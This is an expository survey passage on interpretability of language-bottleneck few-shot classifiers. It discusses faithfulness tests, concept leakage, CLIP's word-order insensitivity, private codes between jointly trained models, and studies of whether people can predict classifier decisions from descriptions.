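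Suppose the description is "a red circle is to the left of a blue square". Each of 100 query images shows exactly one red circle to the left of exactly one blue square, and none contains a green or yellow shape. The table shows how many times each of three imaginary classifiers would answer "yes". The fully faithful one applies the whole description, the partly faithful one checks only that the named objects are present, and the unfaithful one ignores the description and compares the query image with the support images.

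| Change | Full faithfulness | Partial faithfulness | No faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| New description: "a green cross is above a yellow triangle" | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| "red" becomes "green" | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| "left" becomes "right" | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Paraphrase: "a blue square is to the right of a red circle" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Support images removed | 100 | 100 | about 50, if it guesses |

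Replacing the whole description reveals a classifier that doesn't use it, but not one that uses only part of it and fails only when "left" is changed to "right". An experimenter therefore has to test each part of the description separately. The experimenter also needs images that fit the new description, because without them a classifier that answers "no" to any unfamiliar sentence would produce the same zeros as a fully faithful one.

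The paraphrase makes no difference to these three classifiers, but it would reveal a classifier that depends on particular wording. If "yes" answers fell to 70 after a paraphrase, the experimenter couldn't assume that changes after other edits were caused by the change in meaning.

A true bottleneck always passes the last test, since its interpreter never receives the support images. The test can therefore reveal a bypass, but passing it doesn't show that the interpreter uses the description properly.

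Real classifiers will usually fall between these extremes. If changing "left" to "right" in the description reduced the number of "yes" answers from 90 to 30, the edit would have reversed 60 of the 90 answers it should have reversed. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and note that the degree can differ between tasks and types of input. They also advise against using correct labels to measure it. An experimenter should instead compare the classifier's answer with what the edited description implies, even if that description is wrong about the concept.

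Andreas and colleagues replaced the descriptions L3 inferred with the true ones, and L3's accuracy rose. The text therefore affects L3's predictions, but this result can't show which words matter.

### PEEB

The bird classifier PEEB provides a worked example with real photographs. GPT-4 wrote a phrase describing each of 12 body parts for every species. PEEB locates these parts in a photograph, compares each one with the corresponding phrase, and adds up the similarities:

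score of species *c* = Σ (features of part *k* · encoded phrase for part *k* of species *c*), summed over the 12 parts

PEEB labels the photograph as the species with the highest score. GPT-4 writes the phrases without seeing a support set, so PEEB is not a few-shot classifier and can only show how an interpreter responds to text.

In one experiment, *PEEB* replaces each phrase in a species' description with one from an arbitrary other species. It does the same to Menon and Vondrick's CLIP-based classifier, whose prompts contain both a species name and a description. The table gives accuracy on the 200 species in Birds, where random guessing would score 0.5 per cent.

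| Classifier | Original descriptions | Swapped descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| PEEB | 64.33 | 0.88 |
| CLIP-based, with species names | 53.78 | 52.88 |
| CLIP-based, without species names | 5.89 | 0.59 |

The CLIP-based classifier's accuracy comes almost entirely from the bird names in its prompts, even though the prompts also describe beaks and wings. PEEB, by contrast, clearly depends on its descriptions.

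This dependence doesn't prove that PEEB uses the phrases in their ordinary sense. PEEB had trained on these phrases together with other photographs of the same species, so a phrase could have served as a name for the species. People who checked the phrases for 20 species found that 45 per cent did not accurately describe the birds, yet PEEB was still fairly accurate overall.

PEEB reached 41.7 per cent accuracy on species that never appeared in its training, so its phrases must do more than act as substitutes for the names of species it has seen. Correcting some of the phrases raised accuracy by about 10 points for the species they described, which also suggests that their content matters.

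A more specific edit to PEEB's descriptions also gave an encouraging result. PEEB had no entry for the eastern bluebird and labelled a photograph of one as an indigo bunting, another blue bird. The researchers copied the bunting's 12 phrases into a new entry and changed those for the throat and wings to match a bird guide. PEEB then labelled the photograph correctly, and the similarity for the wings rose from 0.57 to 0.74. But this is a single photograph, and a full test would also check whether photographs of indigo buntings kept their correct label. Changing "red throat" to "no red throat" might have little effect because, according to the paper, PEEB's text encoder handles negation poorly.

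### Information that leaks through named concepts

Information can also leak through a bottleneck whose parts all have readable names. The models in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) score an image on named concepts, such as bone spurs in an X-ray, and predict the label from those scores alone.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a model that predicts only from inferred concepts to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Its only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the images contained no fours or fives. The correct value of both concepts was always "no", so the model should have scored 50 per cent, but it scored 69 per cent. The concept scores were probabilities, and a digit that looks slightly more like a four gets a slightly higher probability of being a four, so the scores still carried information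 about each digit's shape.

Leakage can be much worse when both halves of the model train together. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, used knee X-rays to predict the severity of arthritis. A jointly trained model had an error of 0.42 with all ten concepts and 0.45 with just one. A predictor given the true value of that one concept had an error of 0.78, so the jointly trained model must have been passing other information through the concept's score. When the two halves trained separately, the error with that concept was 0.79, about the same as with its true value.

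A system that passes on only text does not leak information through small differences in probability. Such leakage becomes possible again if the system also passes on the probabilities of candidate rules, as Ellis's averaging model does. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), replacing concept scores with yes-or-no values brought accuracy back down to about 50 per cent on datasets whose concepts were uninformative by design.

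But yes-or-no values can also leak information when there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues created meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of possible images and recording which side each digit fell on. A network using these values classified digits as odd or even with 55.8 per cent accuracy from one concept, 73.3 per cent from ten and 78.3 per cent from a hundred.

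This part of the problem carries over to text, because a sentence is also a combination of discrete choices. A proposer could write "a red circle is to the left of a blue square" for some support sets and "a blue square is to the right of a red circle" for others. The two sentences mean the same thing, but the choice between them could convey one extra bit of information.

An interpreter would have to learn to use that extra information, and L3's has little opportunity to do so because it trains only on true descriptions, much like the separately trained models of Margeloiu and colleagues. The risk is greater if the text itself is optimized for classification accuracy, as in the captioning system of Saifullah and colleagues. A few-shot interpreter also sees the query image directly, whereas in a concept bottleneck the scores have to carry all the information about that image. The concern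 for few-shot classifiers is therefore what the description carries about the support set beyond its ordinary meaning.

### Do programs tie the rule to the outcome?

Langenfeld and colleagues argue that executable programs provide "a verifiable link between reasoning and outcome" and make failures easier to diagnose. This is true of the link between a program and its labels, because we can be certain which labels an edit to the program will change. No neural interpreter offers that certainty. For example, if a program labels a shape elongated when its circularity is below 0.60, lowering the threshold to 0.50 relabels exactly the shapes between 0.50 and 0.60.

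The link between the English rule and the program is weaker, because the labelled diagrams also shape the code and its thresholds. Editing the rule after the program is written would have no effect, because the program doesn't refer to it.

To test whether the rule causes the prediction, an experimenter would have to replace the rule before the model writes any code. If the model received the rule for another problem and still wrote programs that sorted the held-out diagrams well, their success would depend mostly on the labelled diagrams. Measuring accuracy with the true rule can't settle this, because the model had the labelled diagrams as well. When the system falls back on the model's own labels, no executable program links the rule to the prediction.

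In Ellis's Number Game model, the prediction depends more directly on the rule, because Codex translated each English rule into Python without seeing the examples. Doing the same for images would mean choosing a threshold for "elongated" from the word alone, and that threshold would often be wrong. Another option is to fit the threshold to the examples and state it in the description, as in "circularity below 0.60". If a separate model wrote the program from that description alone, the system would have a language bottleneck again, and an experimenter could test it by changing the number.

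## Does the interpreter read the description as a person would?

Intervention tests edit a description and compare the classifier's answers with what the new text implies in English. But the description's effect on predictions depends on how the interpreter uses it, which may differ from how a person would read it. A description can therefore determine every prediction and still mislead a reader.

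### What a description means to the system

An interpreter could respond only to the word "circle". It would answer "yes" if the description contains that word and the image contains a circle, and "no" otherwise. The table compares its answers with those of an ordinary reader when the description is "a red circle above a square".

| Query image | Interpreter | Reader |
|---|---|---|
| a red circle above a square | yes | yes |
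| a square above a red circle | yes | no |
| a blue circle on its own | yes | no |
| a red triangle above a square | no | no |

The description determines this interpreter's predictions, since the interpreter never receives the support images and deleting "circle" from the description would turn every "yes" into a "no". But a person reading the description would wrongly conclude that the classifier also checks for colour and position.

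One way to make this precise is to define the meaning of a description *w* for an interpreter *f* as the set of images it accepts:

*M*(*w*) = all images *x* for which *f*(*x*, *w*) is at least 0.5

For this interpreter, "a red circle above a square", "a circle" and even "no circle" have the same meaning, though a reader would match each to a different set of images. The interpreter misreads a description to the extent that the images it accepts differ from those a reader would accept, and a test detects this only if it includes images on which the interpreter and the reader disagree. ShapeWorld has few such images, which helps explain how L3 could often answer correctly from descriptions that did not match the true ones.

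An interpreter that always treats "circle" as "square" has a private code, and it could be perfectly accurate with a proposer that makes the same swap. Random errors alone do not amount to a private code. If an interpreter mislabels one image in ten for no consistent reason, it is unreliable but may still give words their ordinary meaning.

### Five kinds of interpreter

Interpreters differ in where their words get their meaning, and therefore in how they tend to go wrong.

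| Interpreter | What fixes the meaning | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the task's captions, as in L3 | the images that accompany each caption in training | uses any shortcut that works on those images |
| Frozen image-text model, such as CLIP | captions and images from the web | responds to which words are present more than to how they relate |
| Large multimodal model | broad pretraining, then training to follow instructions | misreads the image or makes mistakes in carrying out the rule |
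| Program executor | the definition of the programming language | runs code that may not match the English rule |
| Person | ordinary usage | applies vague words differently from other people, or loses concentration |

Only the program executor interprets its input by rules that anyone can look up, but another component must first translate the English description into code.

Human readers are an imperfect standard too. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to compare rules written by GPT-4 with rules written by people. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the workers' agreement was 0.53 on how well a rule fitted the examples, but only 0.13 on how clear it was. So it makes sense to fault an interpreter for departing from ordinary usage only on images where most readers would give the same answer.

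Scrambling the words in LSL's training captions made little difference on ShapeWorld. Mu and colleagues suggest that the model can often work out the relation in a scrambled caption from the shapes that consistently appear in the images. But LSL uses no text when it labels images, so it has no interpreter, and the experiment measures only how much word order matters in training captions. Testing whether an interpreter uses word order would require shuffling the descriptions that a trained L3 receives at test time.

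### Word order and random words in CLIP

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, tested whether CLIP and similar models could pick the right caption for an image from two containing the same words, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". A model that ignored how the words relate would score 50 per cent. CLIP scored 56 per cent on spatial relations, 61 per cent on verbs, and 62 per cent when the captions swapped attributes, as in "the black jacket and the blue sky" and "the blue jacket and the black sky". BLIP scored 88 per cent on attributes but only 66 per cent on spatial relations.

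The likely cause is how these models train. CLIP receives a batch of images and captions and learns to match each image to its caption. A batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so the model can match almost every pair without using word order. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words in the captions of two standard test sets, most models became only slightly worse at finding the right caption for an image.

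They then trained CLIP further on batches that included similar images and captions with swapped words. The new model, NegCLIP, scored 81 per cent on relations and 71 per cent on attributes, with no substantial loss on standard tests. The weakness was therefore at least partly due to the choice of training examples, and more of the same data might not have removed it.

These results are from 2022 and do not describe current multimodal models. In the RuleForge experiments, GPT-6-Sol drew correct scenes from 85 per cent of the true rules it received. A model that ignored how the words in a rule relate would find this difficult. But CLIP remains a convenient interpreter, and LLM-Mutate relies on it. Replacing "left" with "right" in a description might hardly change the answers of a classifier that uses CLIP.

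CLIP can also benefit from a description without using its content. Some classifiers extend a category name with details from a language model, as in "waffle, which has a round shape", and average CLIP's scores over several such prompts. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced those details with random words such as "foot loud" or random characters such as "jmhj, !J#m". The table gives the percentage of images labelled correctly.

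| Text added to the category name | Birds | Average of eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3's details for that category | 52.5 | 58.6 |
| The same random selection of GPT-3's details for every category | 52.6 | 58.2 |
| Random words and characters | 52.4 | 58.6 |

Random text raised accuracy as much as the real details did. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging, since scores from many prompts give a steadier estimate of how CLIP represents the category name than a score from one prompt. Accuracy fell when they used only the score of the best-matching detail, which should have been especially informative if the content mattered. Adding the real details to the random text and a broad label such as "food" did raise average accuracy from 59.5 to 60.2 per cent, but Roth and colleagues suspect that much of this gain also comes from noise, though of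 a different kind.

Every one of these prompts includes the category name, so the experiment does not show that CLIP ignores a description given without the name. LLM-Mutate's lists contain no names, and accuracy rose well above guessing as the search improved them. The finding also means that when adding a description raises accuracy, researchers need to check that random text of the same length does not raise it equally.

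### A model that misapplies its own rules

Qiu and colleagues tested whether a language model can act on the rules it proposes by keeping GPT-4's rules fixed and changing only the interpreter. GPT-4 proposed five rules, software tested them on the given examples, and GPT-4 revised the best one after receiving that rule's mistakes, for up to three rounds. The researchers then tested the final rule on new inputs. Unlike the programs in *Hypothesis Search*, the interpreter had no access to the original examples, so the rule was a language bottleneck.

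The four datasets needed different software:

- In ACRE, certain objects turn on a light. The rule says which objects do so, and the software checks whether any of them is present.
- In MiniSCAN, made-up words stand for sequences of colours. If "siun" means BLUE and "mcneilt" means "three times", then "siun mcneilt" becomes BLUE BLUE BLUE. The rules form a small grammar, which a parser applies.
- List Functions has number lists like those described earlier. GPT-4 translates its English rule into Python from the sentence alone, and the computer runs the program.
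- MiniARC has coloured grids of five by five cells, which GPT-4 receives as numbers. It also uses English rules and Python.

In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of new inputs answered correctly. The second is the percentage of problems in which every new input was answered correctly.

| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers from the examples | 64.0 / 28.0 | 61.7 / 0.0 | 65.1 / 39.6 | 33.1 / 13.8 |
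| GPT-4 applies its rule | 77.8 / 47.0 | 67.6 / 0.0 | 65.8 / 50.0 | 10.8 / 5.4 |
| Software applies the same rule | 82.5 / 59.0 | 93.3 / 85.0 | 71.2 / 61.2 | 18.7 / 14.6 |

GPT-4 did worse than the software on every dataset. The drop was most striking on MiniSCAN, where accuracy on individual inputs fell from 93.3 to 67.6 per cent and the share of fully solved problems fell from 85 per cent to zero. Accuracy on individual inputs is the better measure, because the share of solved problems exaggerates the difference. Each problem has ten new inputs, so an interpreter that got each one right 67.6 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would fully solve only 2 per cent of problems.

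The two interpreters also seem to make different kinds of mistakes. With 93.3 per cent accuracy and independent errors, the parser would have fully solved about 50 per cent of problems, but it solved 85 per cent. Its errors must have been concentrated in a few problems, presumably those with a wrong rule, while GPT-4's were spread across all of them. A reader who knows the rule can therefore predict the parser's output exactly, but can't tell which of GPT-4's answers will be wrong.

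GPT-4 seems to have understood many of the rules that it applied badly, so these results do not show that it misunderstood the words. On List Functions, it did worse when it applied an English rule itself than when it turned the same sentence into a program, and Qiu and colleagues found that the programs often expressed the rule faithfully. The largest gap was on MiniSCAN, where the rules are written in grammar notation rather than English. A careful person using that grammar might also make mistakes while expanding a long command.

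The comparison may also have favoured the software, because the search kept the rules that worked best when the software applied them. In a separate test, GPT-4 both checked and applied its own rules. It got 67.4 per cent of list inputs and 15.1 per cent of MiniARC inputs right, slightly more than with the rules the software had chosen. But it did worse on ACRE, with 70.0 per cent, and on MiniSCAN, with 46.3 per cent. So the way the rules were chosen doesn't explain most of the gap.

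More elaborate prompting did not help either. Telling GPT-4 to think step by step lowered the share of ACRE problems it fully solved from 47 to 25 per cent, and voting over five answers made little difference. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 also applied their own rules less accurately than the software did.

In one version of the experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an early multimodal model, pictures of the MiniARC grids. Software applying the rules GPT-4V inferred got 6.0 per cent of the new grids right, and GPT-4V got 0.5 per cent when it applied them itself. Both scores are too low to be much evidence of how the model interprets rules. All these models are also several generations old, and current ones would probably make far fewer mistakes on such short rules.

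### When writing the description is the harder step

In a different setting, the interpreter was more reliable than the model that wrote the description. In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025), one language model summarised a student's past answers and another, the interpreter, predicted future answers from the summary alone. A summary might describe a student who has mastered multiplication but gets it wrong whenever one of the numbers is 6.

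In a test on simulated students, whose true pattern of strengths and mistakes was known, GPT-4o predicted answers with 98 per cent accuracy from a true summary of that pattern and about 80 per cent from summaries it wrote itself. Roughly 18 of its 20 percentage points of error therefore came from writing the summary. L3's errors on ShapeWorld came mostly from interpreting the description, since most of them remained even when it was given the true one.

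The contrast probably arises because the interpreters have different tasks. GPT-4o only has to notice a 6 in a written question to apply "gets multiplication by 6 wrong", although discovering that the number 6 explains a student's errors means comparing dozens of answers. A MiniSCAN interpreter has to apply several grammar rules in the right order, and L3's interpreter has to find shapes in pixels. Good results with written arithmetic questions therefore don't show that a model will interpret descriptions of images equally well.

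Berthon and van der Schaar also paired strong and weak models. Accuracy was 5 to 10 per cent higher when GPT-4o wrote summaries for weaker models than when weaker models wrote summaries for GPT-4o. So other models could use GPT-4o's summaries, which is some evidence that the summaries did not depend on a private code.

A summary can help prediction and still be partly wrong. One simulated student had mastered subtraction but made mistakes with negative numbers and with the number 6. A model trained to make its summaries more predictive wrote that subtraction was a weakness and that the student struggled to multiply by "6 or 7". A teacher might then set unnecessary subtraction exercises, even though the summary would lead to correct predictions for many of the student's answers.

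### How private codes arise

The clearest route to a private code is to train the proposer and the interpreter together and reward them only for accurate predictions. Let π be any one-to-one exchange of sentences, such as swapping "circle" and "square" wherever they occur. Suppose a new proposer writes π(*w*) whenever the old one would have written *w*, and a new interpreter treats π(*w*) exactly as the old one treated *w*:

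*q*′(π(*w*) | *S*) = *q*(*w* | *S*) and *f*′(*x*, π(*w*)) = *f*(*x*, *w*)

The two changes cancel out, so the new system makes the same predictions for every support set and query image:

Σ *q*′(*w* | *S*) × *f*′(*x*, *w*) = Σ *q*(*w* | *S*) × *f*(*x*, *w*), summed over all sentences *w*

Both systems have the same accuracy, so training for accuracy does not favor English. Eight words can be assigned to ShapeWorld's eight shapes in 8!, or 40,320, ways, and only one of these matches ordinary usage. Networks already trained on English will probably start from that assignment, but the reward does not stop them from using a word differently if that improves accuracy.

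An interpreter trained alone can also learn new meanings for words if it learns from another model's text. The disaster classifier that Udo and Koshinaka trained on CLIP Interrogator's output often received irrelevant phrases, such as "movie poster" and "youtube video screenshot". If "youtube video screenshot" appeared more often with news footage of floods, the classifier could learn to treat it as a sign of flooding. Udo and Koshinaka suggest instead that the extra phrases worked like data augmentation, the practice of adding varied copies of the training data.

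Similarly, Berthon and van der Schaar trained a small model to predict students' answers from GPT-5's summaries, and it did so more accurately than GPT-5. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the small model learned more about how students behave or learned that some of GPT-5's habitual phrases go with wrong answers.

Searching over many sentences can produce a misleading description even when the interpreter never changes. Suppose a support set has four positive and four negative images, and the interpreter, given a nonsense sentence, labels each image at random with even odds. One nonsense sentence in 256 will then fit all eight images. The chance of finding at least one that fits is 4 per cent in a search over ten such sentences and 98 per cent in a search over a thousand.

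A sentence that fits by luck will do no better than guessing on query images, so testing it on more labelled images will expose it. A private code, which is nonsense to a person but gets a consistent and useful response from the interpreter, will pass that test, so a search will keep it even with many labelled images. The string of repeated "bern" that an image-captioning system produced for a spaniel may be an example.

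An experiment with "continuous prompts" shows how far a text can depart from its function. A continuous prompt is a list of vectors that takes the place of a written instruction to a language model. Training adjusts the vectors until the model does a task well, and people sometimes try to read the result by replacing each vector with the nearest word. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained such prompts for GPT-2 with an extra term in the loss:

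total loss = task loss + γ × distance between the prompt and a chosen text

Researchers chose 62 texts unrelated to the task, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. When the model sorted film reviews into positive and negative, accuracy fell only from 92.4 to 91.9 per cent, although the words nearest to the prompts matched the chosen texts almost perfectly. Across five tasks, the nearest words usually matched the texts closely, with a relative loss in accuracy of about 2 per cent or less. The effect was stronger in larger models.

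Optimised vectors are not a language bottleneck, because the model receives the vectors, not the words nearest to them. The real instruction is in the small differences between each vector and its nearest word, and passing on only the words would remove those differences. The result still shows that designers should not optimise vectors, print the nearest words and call them the classifier's description.

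### Remedies and their costs

A frozen interpreter can't learn new meanings to match the proposer's, so the exchange of sentences described above no longer works. Berthon and van der Schaar trained a summary-writing model this way, rewarding it for the accuracy of a second model whose weights stayed fixed. GPT-5 judged the summaries to be closer to the truth and more specific as training progressed, but they did not become significantly better at detecting students' particular misconceptions.

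Freezing the interpreter leaves its faults in place. CLIP will remain insensitive to word order, and the system loses any accuracy it could gain by adapting the interpreter to the task. A search can also still find text that exploits the interpreter's existing quirks.

Testing the descriptions with a second interpreter can reveal such text. An ordinary sentence should work with any competent interpreter, whereas a private code should work mainly with the one it developed around. The second interpreter may simply be less accurate, so the test also needs true descriptions for comparison. These figures are invented:

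| Source of the description | Original interpreter | Second interpreter | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| True description | 88 | 84 | 4 |
| Proposer | 85 | 65 | 20 |

The second interpreter loses 4 points with the true descriptions and 20 with the proposer's, so 16 points of the loss need another explanation. The proposer may be using a private code, or its sentences could be longer or more complicated, which the second interpreter has particular trouble with. The experiment by Qiu and colleagues resembles half of this test, since it replaced software with GPT-4 as the interpreter of GPT-4's rules. Without the same comparison for correct rules, we can't tell whether the rules were unusual or GPT-4 was bad at applying any rule.

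A second interpreter also requires more computation, and it has to be substantially different from the first. Two models trained on similar web data may share the same odd associations, and a private code could then work with both. A program executor or a person would be more independent, but the executor needs the description translated into code, and using a person is slow and expensive.

Paraphrasing can counter codes that depend on exact wording. A separate model could rewrite each candidate description several times, and the search could choose the candidate whose paraphrases fit the support set best on average. If a description works only because it mentions the square before the circle, its paraphrases should do badly. With ten candidates and four support images, an interpreter normally makes 40 judgements. Scoring five paraphrases of each candidate instead takes 200. Paraphrasing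 can also remove legitimate detail, for instance by turning "at least three times as long as wide" into "elongated".

Scoring fluency is cheaper. The search adds the log probability that a language model gives to the sentence, with a weight α:

score(*w*) = Σ log *f*(*x*, *w*) + α log *P*(*w*), summed over the positive support images *x*

Berthon and van der Schaar's training formula has a related term that penalises the summarising model for writing differently from how it did before training. Such terms discourage strings of repeated words, but Akinwande and colleagues found that they don't guarantee readable text. A high weight can also make the search select a common phrase over an accurate one.

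Making rules easier to read doesn't necessarily make them more useful to the interpreter. For a MiniARC puzzle based on Tetris, people wrote rules about sliding blocks down and removing complete rows, while GPT-4 listed conditions on individual cells. Qiu and colleagues then gave GPT-4 hints about movement, shapes and colours. Some of its rules became more readable, with words such as "mirror" and "L-shape", but accuracy on new grids was 17.8 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent without the hints.

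A fluency score measures how probable a sentence is, so it can't detect an interpreter that reads a fluent description differently from a person. "A red circle above a square" gets the same score whether the interpreter uses the whole description or responds only to "circle".

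## Can a person predict the classifier's decisions from its description?

The most direct way to test whether people read a description as the classifier does is to ask them to predict the classifier's answers from it. This is the test of human simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says how the input would have to change to produce a different one. In later studies, researchers edit the input themselves and ask people what the model will now answer, which makes the responses easier to score.

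In the running example, a forward test would show a person the description "a red circle is to the left of a blue square" and a new image, and ask whether the classifier will accept the image. A counterfactual test would also tell the person that the classifier accepted this image, then show the same image with the circle moved to the right of the square and ask whether the classifier will still accept it. The counterfactual test edits the image, unlike tests of causal faithfulness, which edit the description.

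A classifier's decisions can depend entirely on something that doesn't help a person predict them. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of a model's weights, which determine every output, though nobody can predict an output by reading them.

### Why agreement is a poor measure

Suppose a classifier labels 70 per cent of query images correctly on a yes-or-no test, and a person who knows the concept labels 90 per cent correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 63 per cent of images (0.7 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 3 per cent (0.3 × 0.1), so they agree on 66 per cent even though the person has learned nothing about the classifier.

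Agreement goes up when either the person or the classifier gets better at the task. A person who made no mistakes would agree with this classifier on 70 per cent of images. If the classifier were right 95 per cent of the time, the original person would agree with it on 86 per cent.

Scoring the person's predictions separately on the classifier's right and wrong answers exposes the problem. The person in the example predicts 90 per cent of the right answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones, an average of 50 per cent. The average is always 50 per cent if the person's errors are independent of the classifier's, because someone who labels images correctly with probability *b* scores *b* on the classifier's right answers and 1 − *b* on its wrong ones.

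In practice, the person's errors and the classifier's are not independent. If a circle is almost directly above a square, both may misjudge which is further left, and this would push the average above 50 even if the person had no insight into the classifier. A test therefore also needs a control group that predicts the same answers without seeing the description.

### Predicting image classifiers

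In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested how well 1,150 online participants could predict image classifiers' answers. In each of three rounds, participants saw five example images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. Some participants also saw heatmaps of the five example images, which highlighted the regions that most affected the classifier's answers. A control group saw maps of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the classifier, and another group saw no maps. Nobody saw maps of the test images, because a map might give away the answer.

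The table shows the percentage of answers that participants predicted correctly in the last round, for two of the six heatmap methods.

| Training images shown with | Huskies and wolves | Leaves of two plant families | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated heatmap | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

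Heatmaps helped most with huskies and wolves, where the classifier relied on whether the background was snow or grass. The classifier had misclassified half of the images in that experiment, so participants could not do well by naming the right animal. In the fox experiment, which was balanced in the same way, none of the six methods made a significant difference.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show which parts of an image influence a classifier but not which features of those parts matter. A highlight on a fox's ears doesn't tell a person whether the classifier is responding to their shape or their width. As evidence, they found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two categories looked alike. A concept description could name the feature, such as pointed ears, but these experiments did not test any text.

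*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) also tested image classifiers, with 950 participants in 19 studies. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph with four heatmaps, one for each of four possible species, and tried to pick the species the classifier had predicted. The researchers hid the species' names so that knowledge of birds wouldn't help. Random guessing would score 25 per cent.

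| Source of the heatmaps | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| BagNet | 50.4 | 30.0 |

BagNet adds up the values in each species' heatmap and predicts the species with the highest total, so its heatmaps contain everything needed to work out its prediction. Participants still failed to identify the predicted species in half of the cases where BagNet was right and most of the cases where it was wrong, apparently because the heatmaps for the leading species looked much alike. A language-bottleneck classifier could have a similar problem. A program can apply the rule "circularity below 0.60" to every shape, but few people could tell by eye whether a shape's circularity is 0.58 or 0.62.

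Participants also tended to believe predictions shown with a heatmap, whether they were right or wrong. When Kim and colleagues showed people one bird prediction at a time with its Grad-CAM map, the participants judged 72.4 per cent of the right predictions and 67.2 per cent of the wrong ones to be correct. Asking people whether a description seems convincing would probably be just as unhelpful for finding errors.

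The *HIVE* studies had no group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and such a group could only have guessed. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticizes *HIVE* for simplifying the explanations of classifiers that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, since it hides the numerical scores these classifiers use. Anyone testing a classifier that averages over many rules would likewise have to decide how many of them to show.

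The participants nevertheless valued explanations. On average, they said they would give them up only for a classifier about 6 points more accurate in low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and about 11 points more accurate in high-risk uses. L3 was 7.3 points less accurate than LSL on Birds, a gap between these two thresholds. But the thresholds are stated preferences, and the explanations often failed to help people predict the classifier's decisions.

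### Predicting text classifiers

Two related studies tested whether people could predict the decisions of text classifiers, and one also tested classifiers of tabular data. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students about two classifiers. One labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students predicted a set of the classifier's answers, received explanations, then predicted the same answers again. In the forward test, the explanations were for other examples, so they couldn't reveal the answers. The test used equal numbers of the classifier's right and wrong answers.

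Of the five kinds of explanation, only two clearly helped. LIME, which lists the features that counted most for or against an answer, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points (margin of error 8.8). Showing a similar training example and the features that mattered to the match raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (margin of error 8.6). Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and we would expect about one to look significant by chance even if no explanation helped. Colin and colleagues also object that the students always predicted without explanations first, so some of the improvement could come from practice.

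The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its answer. These ratings did not reliably predict success. For film reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

An explanation that gives only a sufficient condition doesn't help a reader predict the classifier's decision when that condition is absent. For example, one classifier labelled a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and according to the explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough for that label. This didn't help a reader predict the label after the opening was changed to "A teary film". Concept descriptions can fail in the same way if a reader can't tell whether "a red circle to the left of a blue square" lists everything the classifier requires or only one combination that it accepts.

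An explanation can also help someone predict an answer merely by repeating it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, correct for this by dividing explanations into two groups. An explanation "leaks" if the answer can be predicted from it without the question. For each item, the gain is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The score gives both groups equal weight:

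LAS = ½ × (average gain for leaking explanations + average gain for the others)

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. On those 80 items, the explanations raise the reader's accuracy from 70 to 100 per cent, a gain of 30 points. On the other 20, they confuse the reader and lower accuracy from 60 to 50 per cent. The unadjusted gain over all 100 items is 22 points, but the adjusted score is only 10.

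The correction made a large difference. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, a language model given one system's explanations could predict 93.7 per cent of that system's answers, but the adjusted score was −15.8. Human-written explanations scored 4.3 on the same questions and 14.7 on a set of common-sense questions.

Concept descriptions should leak the classifier's answers much less. The proposer writes the description before the query image arrives, and the same description is used for images the classifier accepts and images it rejects, so it can't state the answer for any particular image. Studies still need to subtract what people can predict without the description.

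### What people achieve with one another's descriptions

A person might fail to predict a classifier because visual rules are hard to put into words. In *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021) measured how well people can convey such rules to each other, using 400 of ARC's coloured-grid puzzles. One person, the describer, saw the examples and wrote instructions. Another, the builder, saw only the instructions and a new grid, and had to draw the correct result. This resembles a language bottleneck with people as both proposer and interpreter.

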